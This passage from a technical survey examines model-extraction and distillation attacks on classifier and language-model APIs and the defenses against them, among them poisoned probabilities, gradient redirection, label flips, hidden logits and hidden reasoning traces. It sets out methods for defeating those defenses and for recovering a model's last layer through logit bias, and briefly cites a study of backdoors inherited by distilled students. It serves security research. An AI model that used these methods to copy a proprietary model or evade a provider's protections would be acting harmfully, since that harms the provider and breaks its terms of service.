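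In one test, the attacker sent 50,000 general photographs to a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. The student reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under a rival defense, Prediction Poisoning, when both defended classifiers were about 91% accurate. But the undefended classifier was 98.2% accurate, so each defense had lowered accuracy by about seven points. Kariyappa and Qureshi report a loss of less than 0.5% for honest users, but that figure does not apply to this result.

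### Pushing the student in the wrong direction

Tang and colleagues tested Prediction Poisoning under the name MAD and required it to preserve every top label. Without that requirement, it can distort answers further but loses some accuracy.

The method aims at the student's training steps. Let G be a matrix with one row per class, in which row i shows how to change the student's parameters to make class i more likely. Training on the clean vector y moves the parameters in the direction Gᵀy. Prediction Poisoning looks for the vector ŷ that maximizes

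‖ Gᵀŷ / ‖Gᵀŷ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

Both terms have length 1, so this equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the poisoned direction and the proper one. The maximum is 4, when the student would move in exactly the opposite direction. Because the provider can't see the student, it calculates G on a stand-in network.

The returned vector is a mixture, (1 − α) y + α η, in which η is the poison and α now sets its strength for every query. If η puts all its probability on "carrot", the top label for the photograph with probabilities of 0.90 for car and 0.01 for carrot changes once α exceeds 0.47. For a doubtful photograph with 0.40 for car and 0.25 for carrot, it changes once α exceeds 0.13. When α is between these values, the defense preserves the confident label and changes the doubtful one. It can therefore change more of an attacker's labels than of the customers' without trying to tell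 attackers from customers.

Strong poisoning can make a service useless without preventing model theft. As Kariyappa and Qureshi increased α, the accuracy of the protected digit and flower classifiers fell to zero, but the students' accuracy stayed close to 50%. The returned vectors were still similar enough to the clean ones for the students to learn from them.

Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that Adaptive Misinformation avoids this leak because its false vectors are much further from the clean ones. But a distant vector can still be informative. If a two-class model always gave the opposite answer, an attacker could recover every true label by reversing the answers. The misinformation model learns to avoid the correct class, so an attacker might also learn something about that class from the model's lowest probabilities.

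Mazeika and colleagues developed a more flexible method called gradient redirection, which they use in a defense named GRAD². The provider chooses a direction z for the student's parameters and looks for the distorted vector that pushes them furthest that way. The total change to the vector must not exceed ε. The push is a weighted sum,

zᵀGᵀŷ = Σ_i c_i ŷ_i, where c = Gz

so c_i is the value of putting probability on class i. A simple procedure finds the best vector:

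1. Sort the classes by c_i.
2. Add ε/2 to the probability of the class with the highest value, or as much as will fit without exceeding 1.
3. Take the same amount from the classes with the lowest values, emptying each before moving on to the next.

For the car photograph, suppose ε is 1.0, garbage truck has the lowest value and carrot has the highest. The defense adds 0.50 to carrot, taking all 0.09 from garbage truck and the remaining 0.41 from car. It returns 0.49 for car, 0 for garbage truck and 0.51 for carrot, so the top label is wrong.

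Mazeika and colleagues prove that no other vector within the limit pushes the student further in the chosen direction. Their method, gradient redirection, also takes much less computation than Prediction Poisoning, which needs a separate gradient calculation for each class. Gradient redirection computes all the values c_i with about as much computation as running the stand-in network three more times. GRAD² uses the same z for every query, so the pushes add up instead of canceling out.

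In one experiment, the attacker copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Without a defense, the student's error rate was 9.0%. The table shows the error rate when each defense cost the service one point of accuracy:

| Defense | Student error |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 10.4% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 12.6% |
| GRAD² | 16.4% |

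GRAD² nearly doubled the student's errors, but the student was still 83.6% accurate. The increase in errors also required large distortions. When Mazeika and colleagues limited the average total change per vector to 0.2, the student's error under GRAD² was only 10.1%.

The experiment also gave the provider an advantage. Mazeika and colleagues trained the stand-in network on the attacker's queries, assuming the attacker sent them all in one batch. A real provider would have to keep retraining it as queries arrived, without knowing which came from an attacker.

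### Switching to labels

Mazeika and colleagues also trained students only on the top labels from GRAD², using unrelated images to copy CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. These students made more errors than students trained on the full vectors in most settings, but fewer in the more aggressive ones. An attacker can choose either method, so the aggressive settings protect less than the full-vector results suggest. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless take their label-only results as evidence that the defense is robust.

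The clearest case of a defense pushing label-only students below the usual floor comes from Tang and colleagues' tests of Adaptive Misinformation:

| Task | Service accuracy lost | Label-only student, true labels | Label-only student, defended labels | Bayes recovery, defended vectors | Best student, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 0.97 points | 49.10% | 27.27% | 71.61% | 71.28% |
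| Caltech256 | 1.51 points | 72.47% | 67.20% | 82.78% | 83.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 points | 55.54% | 52.84% | 65.59% | 65.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28 points | 83.51% | 80.30% | 87.13% | 87.86% |

On the bird task, the service lost about one point of accuracy and the label-only student lost 22. The classifier was probably unsure about many of the attacker's photographs, since most don't show birds. On the other tasks, the label-only students lost three to five points.

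Bayes recovery removed almost all of the protection, but it relied on a table built around the true clean vectors. The table may matter especially here, because the false answers come from a different model. On the bird task, the best attack without the table trained directly on the returned vectors and reached 52.09%. Against an API that returned only true labels, the best student reached 53.33%. Against an attacker without the table, Adaptive Misinformation therefore protected the bird classifier only slightly better than returning labels alone, and it made the service less accurate.

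The student probably did so much better with the false vectors than with their top labels because the misinformation model gives its answers with low confidence. A student trained on the whole vector gets only a weak false hint, but one trained on the top label gets a definite false answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that an attacker could use low confidence to spot the false answers, and suggest making those answers look more confident.

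A provider could instead run Adaptive Misinformation and return only the top label. The simple label-only attack then gives the 27.27% in the table. Tang and colleagues did not test stronger label-only attacks on this combination, so its real floor could be much higher.

*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) shows how much a better attack can change the result. Wang and colleagues later used this attack against HoneypotNet. It gets more information from labels by covering parts of images:

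1. Train a student on the labels collected so far.
2. Find the part of an image that most influences the student's top label, and cover a rectangle there with random pixels. Try several rectangles and keep the one that lowers the student's confidence in the original label the most.
3. Send some of the covered images to the API. A new label may reveal which other class the picture resembles.
4. Cover random parts of other images, average the student's own predictions for the different versions, and use the averages as extra training answers.

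A bird classifier gave one photograph a probability of 0.136 for Anna's hummingbird and 0.117 for common yellowthroat. The top label alone doesn't show that common yellowthroat was a close second, but covering the part of the photograph that looks like a hummingbird could make the API return common yellowthroat instead.

The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries, alongside the older Knockoff Nets attack. Both used only labels:

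| Defense | Service accuracy | Knockoff Nets student | Black-Box Dissector student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56% | 74.44% | 80.47% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.7 | 89.10% | 73.61% | 78.25% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.9 | 85.14% | 54.98% | 74.40% |
| Prediction Poisoning, weaker setting | 91.56% | 71.83% | 80.01% |
| Prediction Poisoning, stronger setting | 89.45% | 58.01% | 79.23% |

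The strongest settings work well against Knockoff Nets, lowering the student's accuracy by 16 to 19 points. Against the newer attack, they lower the service's own accuracy more than the student's. Adaptive Misinformation with the higher threshold lowered the service's accuracy by 6.4 points and the student's by 6.1. The stronger setting of Prediction Poisoning lowered the service's accuracy by 2.1 points and the student's by 1.2.

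Without the averaged predictions in step 4, the student's accuracy under the higher threshold fell from 74.40% to 61.81%. According to the paper, much of the harm from false labels comes from the student memorizing them, and the averaged predictions make this less likely.

### Random flips

A provider could also change labels at random. With two classes, write the labels as +1 and −1, and suppose the API flips each one with probability ρ. The average returned label is then 1 − 2ρ times the true one, so the useful signal shrinks by that factor. The random error in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To make up for the weaker signal, the attacker therefore needs about

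1 / (1 − 2ρ)²

times as many labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite algorithms that steal a linear classifier at roughly this extra cost. For ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1/0.64, or about 1.56, so an attack that needed 900 labels would need about 1,400. Meanwhile, one customer in ten would get a flipped answer.

More noise forces the thief to make more queries, but soon makes the service useless. At ρ = 0.4 the factor is 25. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 queries without noise and 36,546 at this noise level, using a different algorithm for each. This roughly fortyfold increase raised the bill at Amazon's prices only from $0.09 to $3.65.

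Flips also do little to protect some larger models. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that classify linked items. Their attacker prepares most of the student without queries, either leaving its first layers random or training them on unlabeled data. The attacker then groups the available items, queries the API about one typical item from each group, and trains only the student's final part on the answers.

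The next table shows the results with 100 queries when the API flipped 10% of its labels. The last column counts every flip as making a correct answer wrong, although a few flips would correct wrong answers.

| Dataset | Student, no flips | Student, 10% flips | Service, no flips | Service, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 82.5% | 79.1% | 94.8% | 85.3% |
| CS | 78.4% | 77.9% | 93.9% | 84.5% |
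| Physics | 91.2% | 90.0% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| Photo | 86.8% | 82.5% | 93.0% | 83.7% |
| WikiCS | 65.5% | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.3% |

The students lost 0.5 to 4.3 points of accuracy, while the service would lose 7 to 10. On Physics, the stolen copy would be more accurate than the defended service. Agreement fell further, from 92.7% to 84.1% on Physics, but probably because the researchers compared the student with the flipped answers. If a tenth of those answers are random errors, even an unchanged student's agreement would fall to about 83%.

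Flips can hurt more when the attacker has very few labels. With ten queries on Pubmed, a collection of linked medical papers, the student's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.2%. But the results varied by six or seven points between runs, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

### Fresh noise and fixed wrong answers

If the API decides afresh whether to flip each answer, an attacker can send the same input several times and take the most common label. At ρ = 0.1, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that voting always works when the chance of a wrong answer stays below one half for every input. If an attack needs q queries without noise, the defended attack needs at most

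8q · ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)²

where δ is a small allowed chance of failure. With more than two classes, voting can work even when most answers are wrong. If the API returns the true label 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over nine other classes, each wrong label appears less than 7% of the time.

The provider can defeat voting by returning the same answer whenever an input is repeated. But if the flips are random from one input to the next, they still tend to cancel out as the student learns from many inputs. The factor of 1.56 already applies to an attacker who learns this way, without repeating any query.

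Adaptive Misinformation's errors are harder to average away. The defense always gives the same answer to a given input, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information. The errors also depend on the input, and similar unfamiliar inputs can get similar wrong answers, so adding more of them may reinforce the error.

Randomness that depends on the input can also defeat some attacks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defense by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that draws a slightly different linear classifier for each query. These classifiers agree on most inputs but often disagree near the decision boundary, where an answer may be nearly random. Attacks that search for the boundary failed because they send most of their queries there.

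A simpler attack succeeded by avoiding the boundary search. It sends inputs x_i pointing in random directions, receives labels y_i of +1 or −1, and calculates

v = Σ_i y_i x_i

The direction of v is an estimate of the classifier's weights. A rough copy, with an error of about 0.1 in the weights, took at most 10,000 queries. Reducing the error to 0.001 took about 10 million, so this defense greatly increased the number of queries needed for a precise copy. The rough copy may be enough for someone who only wants a working classifier.

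### Who gets the wrong answers

False answers harm customers with unusual inputs. If a clinic buys a new scanner whose images look different from the training data, Adaptive Misinformation may return deliberately false diagnoses. The clinic would be better off seeing the model's actual low probability, because it would then know to ask a doctor.

These defenses harm attackers less when the attackers have realistic inputs. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests on the bird classifier, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the classifier's accuracy by one point. It raised the student's error from 41.3% to 64.7% when the attacker used unrelated photographs, but only from 40.3% to 53.8% when the attacker used photographs of birds.

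Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-ADD* that someone with enough data like the training set doesn't need to steal a model, because they could train their own. But training a model also takes labels, and an attacker may have thousands of bird photographs and no one to identify the species.

D-ADD tries to avoid false alarms by judging an account's recent queries together. Judging each image separately would flag some honest customers, because they may occasionally send a more unusual image than a thief does. The provider stores the average and spread of the target model's internal features for each class in the training data. It then compares these with the features of the account's recent queries, and the API returns a random label if they differ too much.

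An attacker can't evade this approach by splitting queries among many accounts, as they could with monitors that keep a running total for each user, because splitting the queries doesn't make the images look more normal. A random label contains no information about the true label, so voting can't recover it. But if the API draws a new label each time, an attacker can repeat a query, notice that the answers disagree and switch to other inputs.

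Mei and colleagues report that D-ADD protects strongly against several attacks, whether the API returns probabilities or only labels, with little effect on honest users. D-ADD also adjusts for customers whose data differ from the training set, such as the clinic with the new scanner. It still assumes that honest queries are, overall, more like the training data than a thief's queries are, so an attacker whose images resemble the customers' would be hard to detect.

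*MISLEADER* (2025) describes a defense in which the provider replaces the target model with a group of models trained to imitate it on ordinary inputs while making a simulated student model perform badly. The replacement can give different labels from the original, so the original model's label-only floor no longer applies.

Attackers can still get around this defense if their inputs are like the customers', because the labels they collect are then as accurate as the service itself. A replacement that is right on 95% of customers' inputs also gives these attackers correct labels 95% of the time. Some errors may harm a student model more than others, but the provider can't add many more of them without also giving its customers more wrong answers.

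## Language models that hide or distort token probabilities

A language model's provider can leave the text alone and hide or falsify only the token probabilities behind it. The argument about classifiers applies here too, with text in place of labels. If the text is unchanged, the defense can remove only the advantage that the numbers add:

protection ≤ V(text and true probabilities, q) − V(text, q)

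A provider who returns no probabilities at all reaches this ceiling exactly.

### Text is a random draw

A defense for a classifier only has to preserve the top class. A language model usually samples each token at random, so its defense has to keep the probability of every possible response unchanged.

Suppose a model continues "The sky was" with "blue" with probability 0.60, "gray" with 0.30 and "dark" with 0.10. A defense changes these to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so "blue" still ranks first. If the server samples from the altered probabilities, "blue" appears in 40% of responses instead of 60%, and a text-only attacker collects different training data. The bound must then be based on the new text. It applies in its simple form only if the server samples from the original probabilities and alters only the ones it reports.

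An attacker can detect that kind of falsification by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting. With n draws, the share of "blue" estimates its probability with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

With 100 draws, the standard error of an observed share of 0.60 is 0.049, so a reported probability of 0.40 would be about four standard errors away. About 9,600 draws reduce the standard error to 0.005.

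Sampled text gradually reveals a language model's token probabilities, so the most protection that hiding or distorting them can provide shrinks toward zero as an attacker makes more queries. Repeating a query to a classifier that returns only its top label reveals nothing new, because the same photograph gets the same label every time.

At temperature zero, this advantage disappears. The server always picks the most likely token, so all 9,600 calls return "blue". The attacker learns that "blue" is the most likely token but not whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99, so the text reveals no more than top labels would. Temperatures between zero and one sharpen the probabilities without hiding them. At 0.5, "blue" appears 78% of the time, and an attacker who knows the temperature can recover the original 0.6 by taking the square roots of the three observed shares and rescaling them to sum to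 1.

Estimating a token's probability by counting how often it appears works best at the start of a response. If the model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.9, only about one response in 194 repeats the same first 50 tokens. Estimating the next token's probability to within 0.005 could then take nearly two million responses. Some APIs avoid this problem by letting the caller write the beginning of the response, a feature called prefill. According to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, DeepSeek supports prefill, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

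### The same gradient, with more noise

An attacker who wants a capable student doesn't need a precise estimate at any one position. Let t_i be the target model's probability for token i, and s_i the student's. When the student trains on the full probabilities with cross-entropy, the gradient for its logit i is s_i − t_i, as Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. When it trains on a single sampled token Y, the gradient is s_i − 1 if Y is token i, and s_i otherwise. On average,

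E[s_i − 1{Y = i}] = s_i − P(Y = i) = s_i − t_i

where 1{Y = i} is 1 if Y is token i and 0 if not. The average gradient is the same.

Suppose the student gives "blue" a probability of 0.5. The full probabilities produce a gradient of −0.1, which raises the student's logit a little. A sampled token produces a gradient of −0.5 in 60% of cases and +0.5 in the other 40%, which also averages −0.1. Each sample pushes the student five times as hard, and often in the wrong direction, but the errors tend to cancel over many samples.

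The same holds for the student's parameters, because their gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients with weights that don't depend on which token the server drew. A response of 1,000 tokens gives the student 1,000 such samples. In practice, the attacker trains on the target model's responses, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The equality covers training on text that the target model wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text instead and the target model supplies its probabilities for each next token, so the student learns from its own mistakes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that this method needs logits or probabilities that many closed APIs don't expose. Hiding them blocks this method, but the most protection this can provide depends on whether a text-only method can replace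 it.

### How much noise a student can tolerate

Anshumann and colleagues directly tested the effect of sampling. They trained a 300-million-parameter student language model on web text, adding information from a 3-billion-parameter model at each position. The loss below measures the student's prediction error on held-out text, so lower is better.

| Information about each next token | Student's loss |
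|---|---|
| The actual next token in the web text | 2.81 |
| The five highest probabilities | 2.96 |
| The 12 highest probabilities | 2.87 |
| Random draws, 2.4 different tokens on average | 2.77 |
| Random draws, 12 different tokens on average | 2.75 |
| All probabilities | 2.75 |

Random draws that produced an average of 12 different tokens worked as well as the full probabilities. Even an average of 2.4 gave about two-thirds of the benefit. An ordinary API response contains only one draw at each position, and the experiment started from human text, so an attacker with only text would have more noise to average out.

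Students trained on only the highest probabilities did worse than students trained without any probabilities. A student that trains on just the top five learns to give every other token a probability of zero and becomes overconfident. Image classifiers showed no such problem in Jagielski and colleagues' attack, where training on the top five of 1,000 probabilities worked as well as training on the full set. A language model API that returns five probabilities can therefore mislead a careless attacker, but a simple fix is to assign the leftover probability to the actual next token. When Anshumann and colleagues did this, the loss with five probabilities fell from 2.96 to 2.78.

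*Distillation with Errors* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found a similar tolerance for noise in larger models. Zhang and Li replaced the exact gradient at each position with a random estimate that involved at most 16 tokens and was right on average. Across seven benchmarks, their three students averaged 46.1%, 59.4% and 68.6%, compared with 46.2%, 59.3% and 68.4% for students trained with exact gradients. An attacker without the token probabilities couldn't use this method, because computing the estimate requires all of them. But the result shows that students can learn well from gradients that are correct only on average.

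### Text against probabilities

Plain fine-tuning on text can still be much weaker than training on probabilities. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a 30-billion-parameter one on competition mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of problems:

| Student's training | What it uses | Accuracy |
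|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the target model's answers | Text | 17.3% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | Probabilities | 32.8% |
| ExOPD, a newer on-policy method | Probabilities | 35.3% |
| Rubrics | Text | 45.9% |

If fine-tuning were the best text-only attack, the ceiling would be 18 points. The rubric method removes that gap:

1. The target model writes four answers to a problem, and the student writes eight.
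2. The target model compares them and writes a rubric, a list of four to 12 weighted criteria that a good answer should meet.
3. The target model checks each of the student's answers against the criteria.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers that score well.

The student had no access to the target model's probabilities, but it beat both methods that use them. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the probabilities, which were a poor guide to correctness on one set of problems. On those problems, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only 35% of the time, while the rubric score ranked the correct answer higher 90% of the time.

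An attacker who has probabilities could also use rubrics, so the true ceiling can't be negative, despite these figures. Nobody measured that combination. The comparison also gave every method the same problems but not the same number of calls to the target model. Writing rubrics and grading answers takes extra calls, and a provider might notice a customer who constantly asks its model to grade another model's work. Still, the method works through a commercial API. With GPT-5.2 as the target model and only text available, the same student's score rose from 7.1% to 41.7% on one of the four problem sets.

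An attacker can also train a student on its own text without asking the target model to grade it. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 prompts. They trained a discriminator network to tell these responses from the student's, and rewarded the student when the discriminator mistook its responses for GPT-5-Chat's. GPT-4o scored the results against its own reference answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student improved from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for plain fine-tuning and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself. Because the student started less than two points behind GPT-5-Chat, the test leaves little room to show how much it learned. Chi and colleagues did not compare their method with training on probabilities.

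Probabilities appear to matter more for subtle traits. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) studied how strongly student models pick up a backdoor planted in the target model. Training on text alone produced 77% of the effect of training with logits in a Qwen model and 49% in a Llama model. These figures don't measure accuracy, but they suggest that a text-only copy can be less faithful even when the attacker uses the same prompts.

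### Copying outside the laboratory

OpenAI's API reference still lists log probabilities as an optional output, but *SODA* (2026) describes GPT-5 and Claude as models that give outside distillers only text. Withholding probabilities has not ended concern about distillation. Libon and colleagues discuss public statements that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made about it in 2026.

Anthropic described attackers who wrote prompts to elicit high-quality responses on particular capabilities, or to cover a broad range of tasks for training. OpenAI alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek automated its access to OpenAI's models and sent queries through third-party routers to avoid detection. Both accounts come from companies describing their competitors' conduct, and OpenAI's claim about DeepSeek is only an allegation.

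The methods described do not require token probabilities. An attacker with good prompts and the model's responses can carry out a text-only attack. The relevant defenses instead limit the number of queries, and Libon and colleagues list rate limits, monitoring for coordinated activity, and enforcement of the terms of service. Evading these measures matters more to the attacker than recovering hidden token probabilities.

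### Transforming the logits

A provider that wants to keep offering logits could try to make them useless for training. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, multiply the target model's logits Z by a matrix M before releasing them:

Z′ = MZ, with M = E + AB

where E is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and A and B are much smaller matrices that the defense learns. A full matrix would be impractical, since it would need a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

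The aim is to reduce what the logits Z reveal about the input X beyond the correct next token Y. The conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y) measures this, and it is zero if the logits reveal only Y. Because this quantity is hard to compute for a language model, Fang and colleagues train the matrix on two substitute objectives. They train it to keep the correct next token likely. They also train it to turn the gradient of a stand-in student as far as possible from its original direction, much as Prediction Poisoning does for classifiers. In one run, the average gradient was about 102 degrees from the original.

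The proof given for the defense shows that I(X; Z′ | Y) can't be larger than I(X; Z | Y), but this is true of any fixed transformation, including one that an attacker can reverse completely. An attacker who learned M could usually invert it, as with Wu and colleagues' noise matrix. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the defense was not tested against an adaptive attack.

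Fang and colleagues also describe the ideal outcome of their approach, in which the logits would contain no information except the correct token. Training on them would then "collapse" to ordinary fine-tuning on that token. An attacker can do that with the model's text output alone, so even a perfect defense of this kind would only limit the attacker to what text-only training can achieve.

In their experiments, students trained with defended logits often fell below that floor. Students given logits trained on both the logits and written solutions, weighted equally, while others trained on the written solutions alone. For each case, the table uses the method that worked best with clean logits. "Left" is the drop from that method's result with clean logits to the best result an attacker could get, either by using the defended logits with any of the four methods tested or by ignoring them.

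| Task and Qwen student | No logits | Clean logits | Defended logits | Claimed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 3 billion parameters | 68.4% | 74.1% | 70.2% | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 58.8% | 63.8% | 54.4% | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| MMLU, 3 billion | 59.9% | 61.2% | 59.4% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| MATH, 3 billion | 49.4% | 52.6% | 46.6% | 6.0 | 3.2 |

GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The largest drop that Fang and colleagues highlight, 12 points on GSM8K, comes from a different method with the 1.5-billion-parameter student. An attacker who used that method and then stopped using the logits would lose only about four points. In 41 of the 52 comparisons in the main experiments, the student that used defended logits did worse than the student that used no logits.

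The "no logits" column measures different things for different tasks. For GSM8K and MATH, the written solutions came with the datasets, so the student used nothing from the target model and represents an attacker who chooses not to train on the API's answers. For MMLU, the target model wrote the explanations, and Fang and colleagues kept the ones with correct answers. That student represents a text-only attacker who also has the correct answers to check against.

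The simple form of the bound doesn't apply to this defense, because the matrix also changes the target model's text. The model's accuracy on MATH fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. A student trained on the changed text might do worse than one trained on the original, but Fang and colleagues did not test this. A defense that relies on that effect has to degrade the text, which is a different approach from distorting the logits.

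### What hiding probabilities does stop

Hiding token probabilities can block attempts to recover a model's parameters exactly, even though it may barely slow imitation. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used probabilities from OpenAI's API to recover the last layer of two models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

The last layer turns the model's internal state into logits. If the state is a list of h numbers and the vocabulary has l tokens, the logits are

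z = W g

where g is the state and W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns. Because h is much smaller than l, the logits can vary in only h independent ways. In a toy model with three tokens and h = 1, W might be (2, 1, −1). Every set of logits is then a multiple of those three numbers, such as (4, 2, −2), and one answer reveals the pattern for all the others.

For a real model, the attacker collects sets of logits for many prompts until each new set is a linear combination of earlier sets. The number of linearly independent sets is h, the model's width. The attacker can also recover W from the same logits, except for an unknown h-by-h matrix that mixes its columns.

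OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. If the attacker adds a large bias B to token i, it appears in the top five next to the usual favorite, token R. Their log probabilities y_i and y_R then give the difference between the original logits:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query reveals this difference for four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the width, h, takes fewer because the attacker needs the logits of slightly more than h tokens. Carlini and colleagues found the width of one GPT-3.5 model for $200 and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost $2,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

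After learning of the attack, OpenAI changed its API so that the bias no longer affected the top log probabilities it returned. This blocked the main attacks. Google also changed its API to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Many providers have since restricted token probabilities. Libon and colleagues attribute these restrictions to the risk of extraction.

Hiding probabilities would not have stopped an attacker who could still set the bias. Using only the output text, the attacker can raise the bias for one token until that token replaces the top token. The bias needed equals the difference between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues refined this search until it took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when the API returned log probabilities. To stop the attack, the provider also has to remove or restrict the bias setting.

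Ordinary sampling is a very poor substitute for that setting. The attack needs accurate logits for thousands of tokens, most of which almost never appear. A token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million draws, and measuring that probability accurately would take many times more draws. A student that imitates the model's usual responses doesn't need this information, so withholding token probabilities can stop the exact attack while having little effect on imitation.

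The recovered layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it would contain about 131 million parameters, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. But the width reveals something about a model's size, which companies often keep secret.

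Customers can use the same information to check on the provider. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096. They also showed that the pattern in a model's logits acts as a signature, which lets a customer tell which model an API is running and whether the provider has changed it without notice. They therefore suggest that providers might choose to leave the probabilities available. A provider that hides them protects its last layer but takes this check away from customers.

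## Hiding the reasoning and showing the answer

Providers of reasoning models withhold the reasoning trace, which is more useful to a thief than token probabilities. A student model trained on traces learns how to work through a problem as well as what the answer is.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return a final answer and at most a summary of the reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) estimates from billed tokens that a typical trace from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was about four times as long as its summary. Summaries are meant to prevent theft, but Libon and colleagues note that they also reduce delay.

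### The answer-only floor

If the answers stay the same, the attacker loses only what the traces would have added:

protection ≤ V(traces and answers, q) − V(answers, q)

The last term is the answer-only floor, the best student model an attacker can train on q answers without seeing any of the target model's reasoning. A provider that also shows summaries may get less than this maximum protection, because the attacker can learn from the summaries too.

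"Answer" here means the whole visible reply. For a mathematics problem, this is often a short worked solution rather than a single number, so the floor depends on how much the reply explains. It also depends on what the attacker does with the replies. Libon and colleagues count only prompts and API calls toward an attacker's budget. They leave out filtering, rewriting and training because the provider can't control what happens on the attacker's own computers.

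### Training on stripped replies

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine settings of various output defenses on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The only setting with a large effect removed the working from each reply and returned just the final answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on these replies scored 31.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 67.8% after training on full replies. Its programming score did not fall. A program already contains most of the reasoning behind it, so there was little to remove.

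The 36-point drop is poor evidence about hidden reasoning, though. When Jiang graded the target model on its own stripped replies, its mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The stripping must have lost many correct answers or left them in a form the grader didn't accept. If it did the same to the training data, the student was trained mostly on useless replies. The attacker could also have skipped the training, since Zhang and colleagues measured the same Qwen student at 71.2% on MATH500 without it.

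### Writing reasoning to fit an answer

Zhang and colleagues tested a more capable attacker. A separate helper model learns from an open reasoning model what full reasoning looks like. It then writes plausible reasoning that leads to the target model's answer, and the student trains on both the reasoning and the answer. The written reasoning only has to be useful for training the student, even if it differs from what the target model did.

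They attacked DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose true traces are available for comparison, and GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden. The students were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each trained on one of five kinds of data:

- the target model's answers
- its summaries and answers
- an open model's own traces and answers
- the helper's written reasoning with the target model's answers
- the target model's true traces and answers

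The tests were MATH500, JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming). In the first table the target model is R1, and the attacker has only a much weaker open model with 1.5 billion parameters. R1 doesn't come with summaries, so another model wrote them.

| Student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
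| Nothing | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| R1's summaries and answers | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| The small open model's traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning written from answers | 66.4% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning written from summaries and answers | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| R1's true traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

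On JEEBench, Qwen scores 43.7% when trained on R1's reasoning traces and 21.6% when trained only on its answers, a gap of 22 points. This gap overstates how much hiding the traces protects R1, because Qwen scores 28.3% with no training at all. Training it on reasoning written from the same answers raises its score to 29.7%, which reduces the protection to 14 points. If the provider also shows summaries, Qwen reaches 36.3%, and the protection falls to about seven points.

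Plain training on answers is therefore a poor measure of the answer-only floor. It lowered Qwen's MATH500 score from 71.2% to 61.0%, but that drop doesn't show that R1's answers are useless to a thief. The results for GPT-5.4 mini are more extreme. Llama scored 13.0% on MATH500 after training on that model's answers alone, and 47.2% after training on the same answers with reasoning written by a helper trained on R1's traces.

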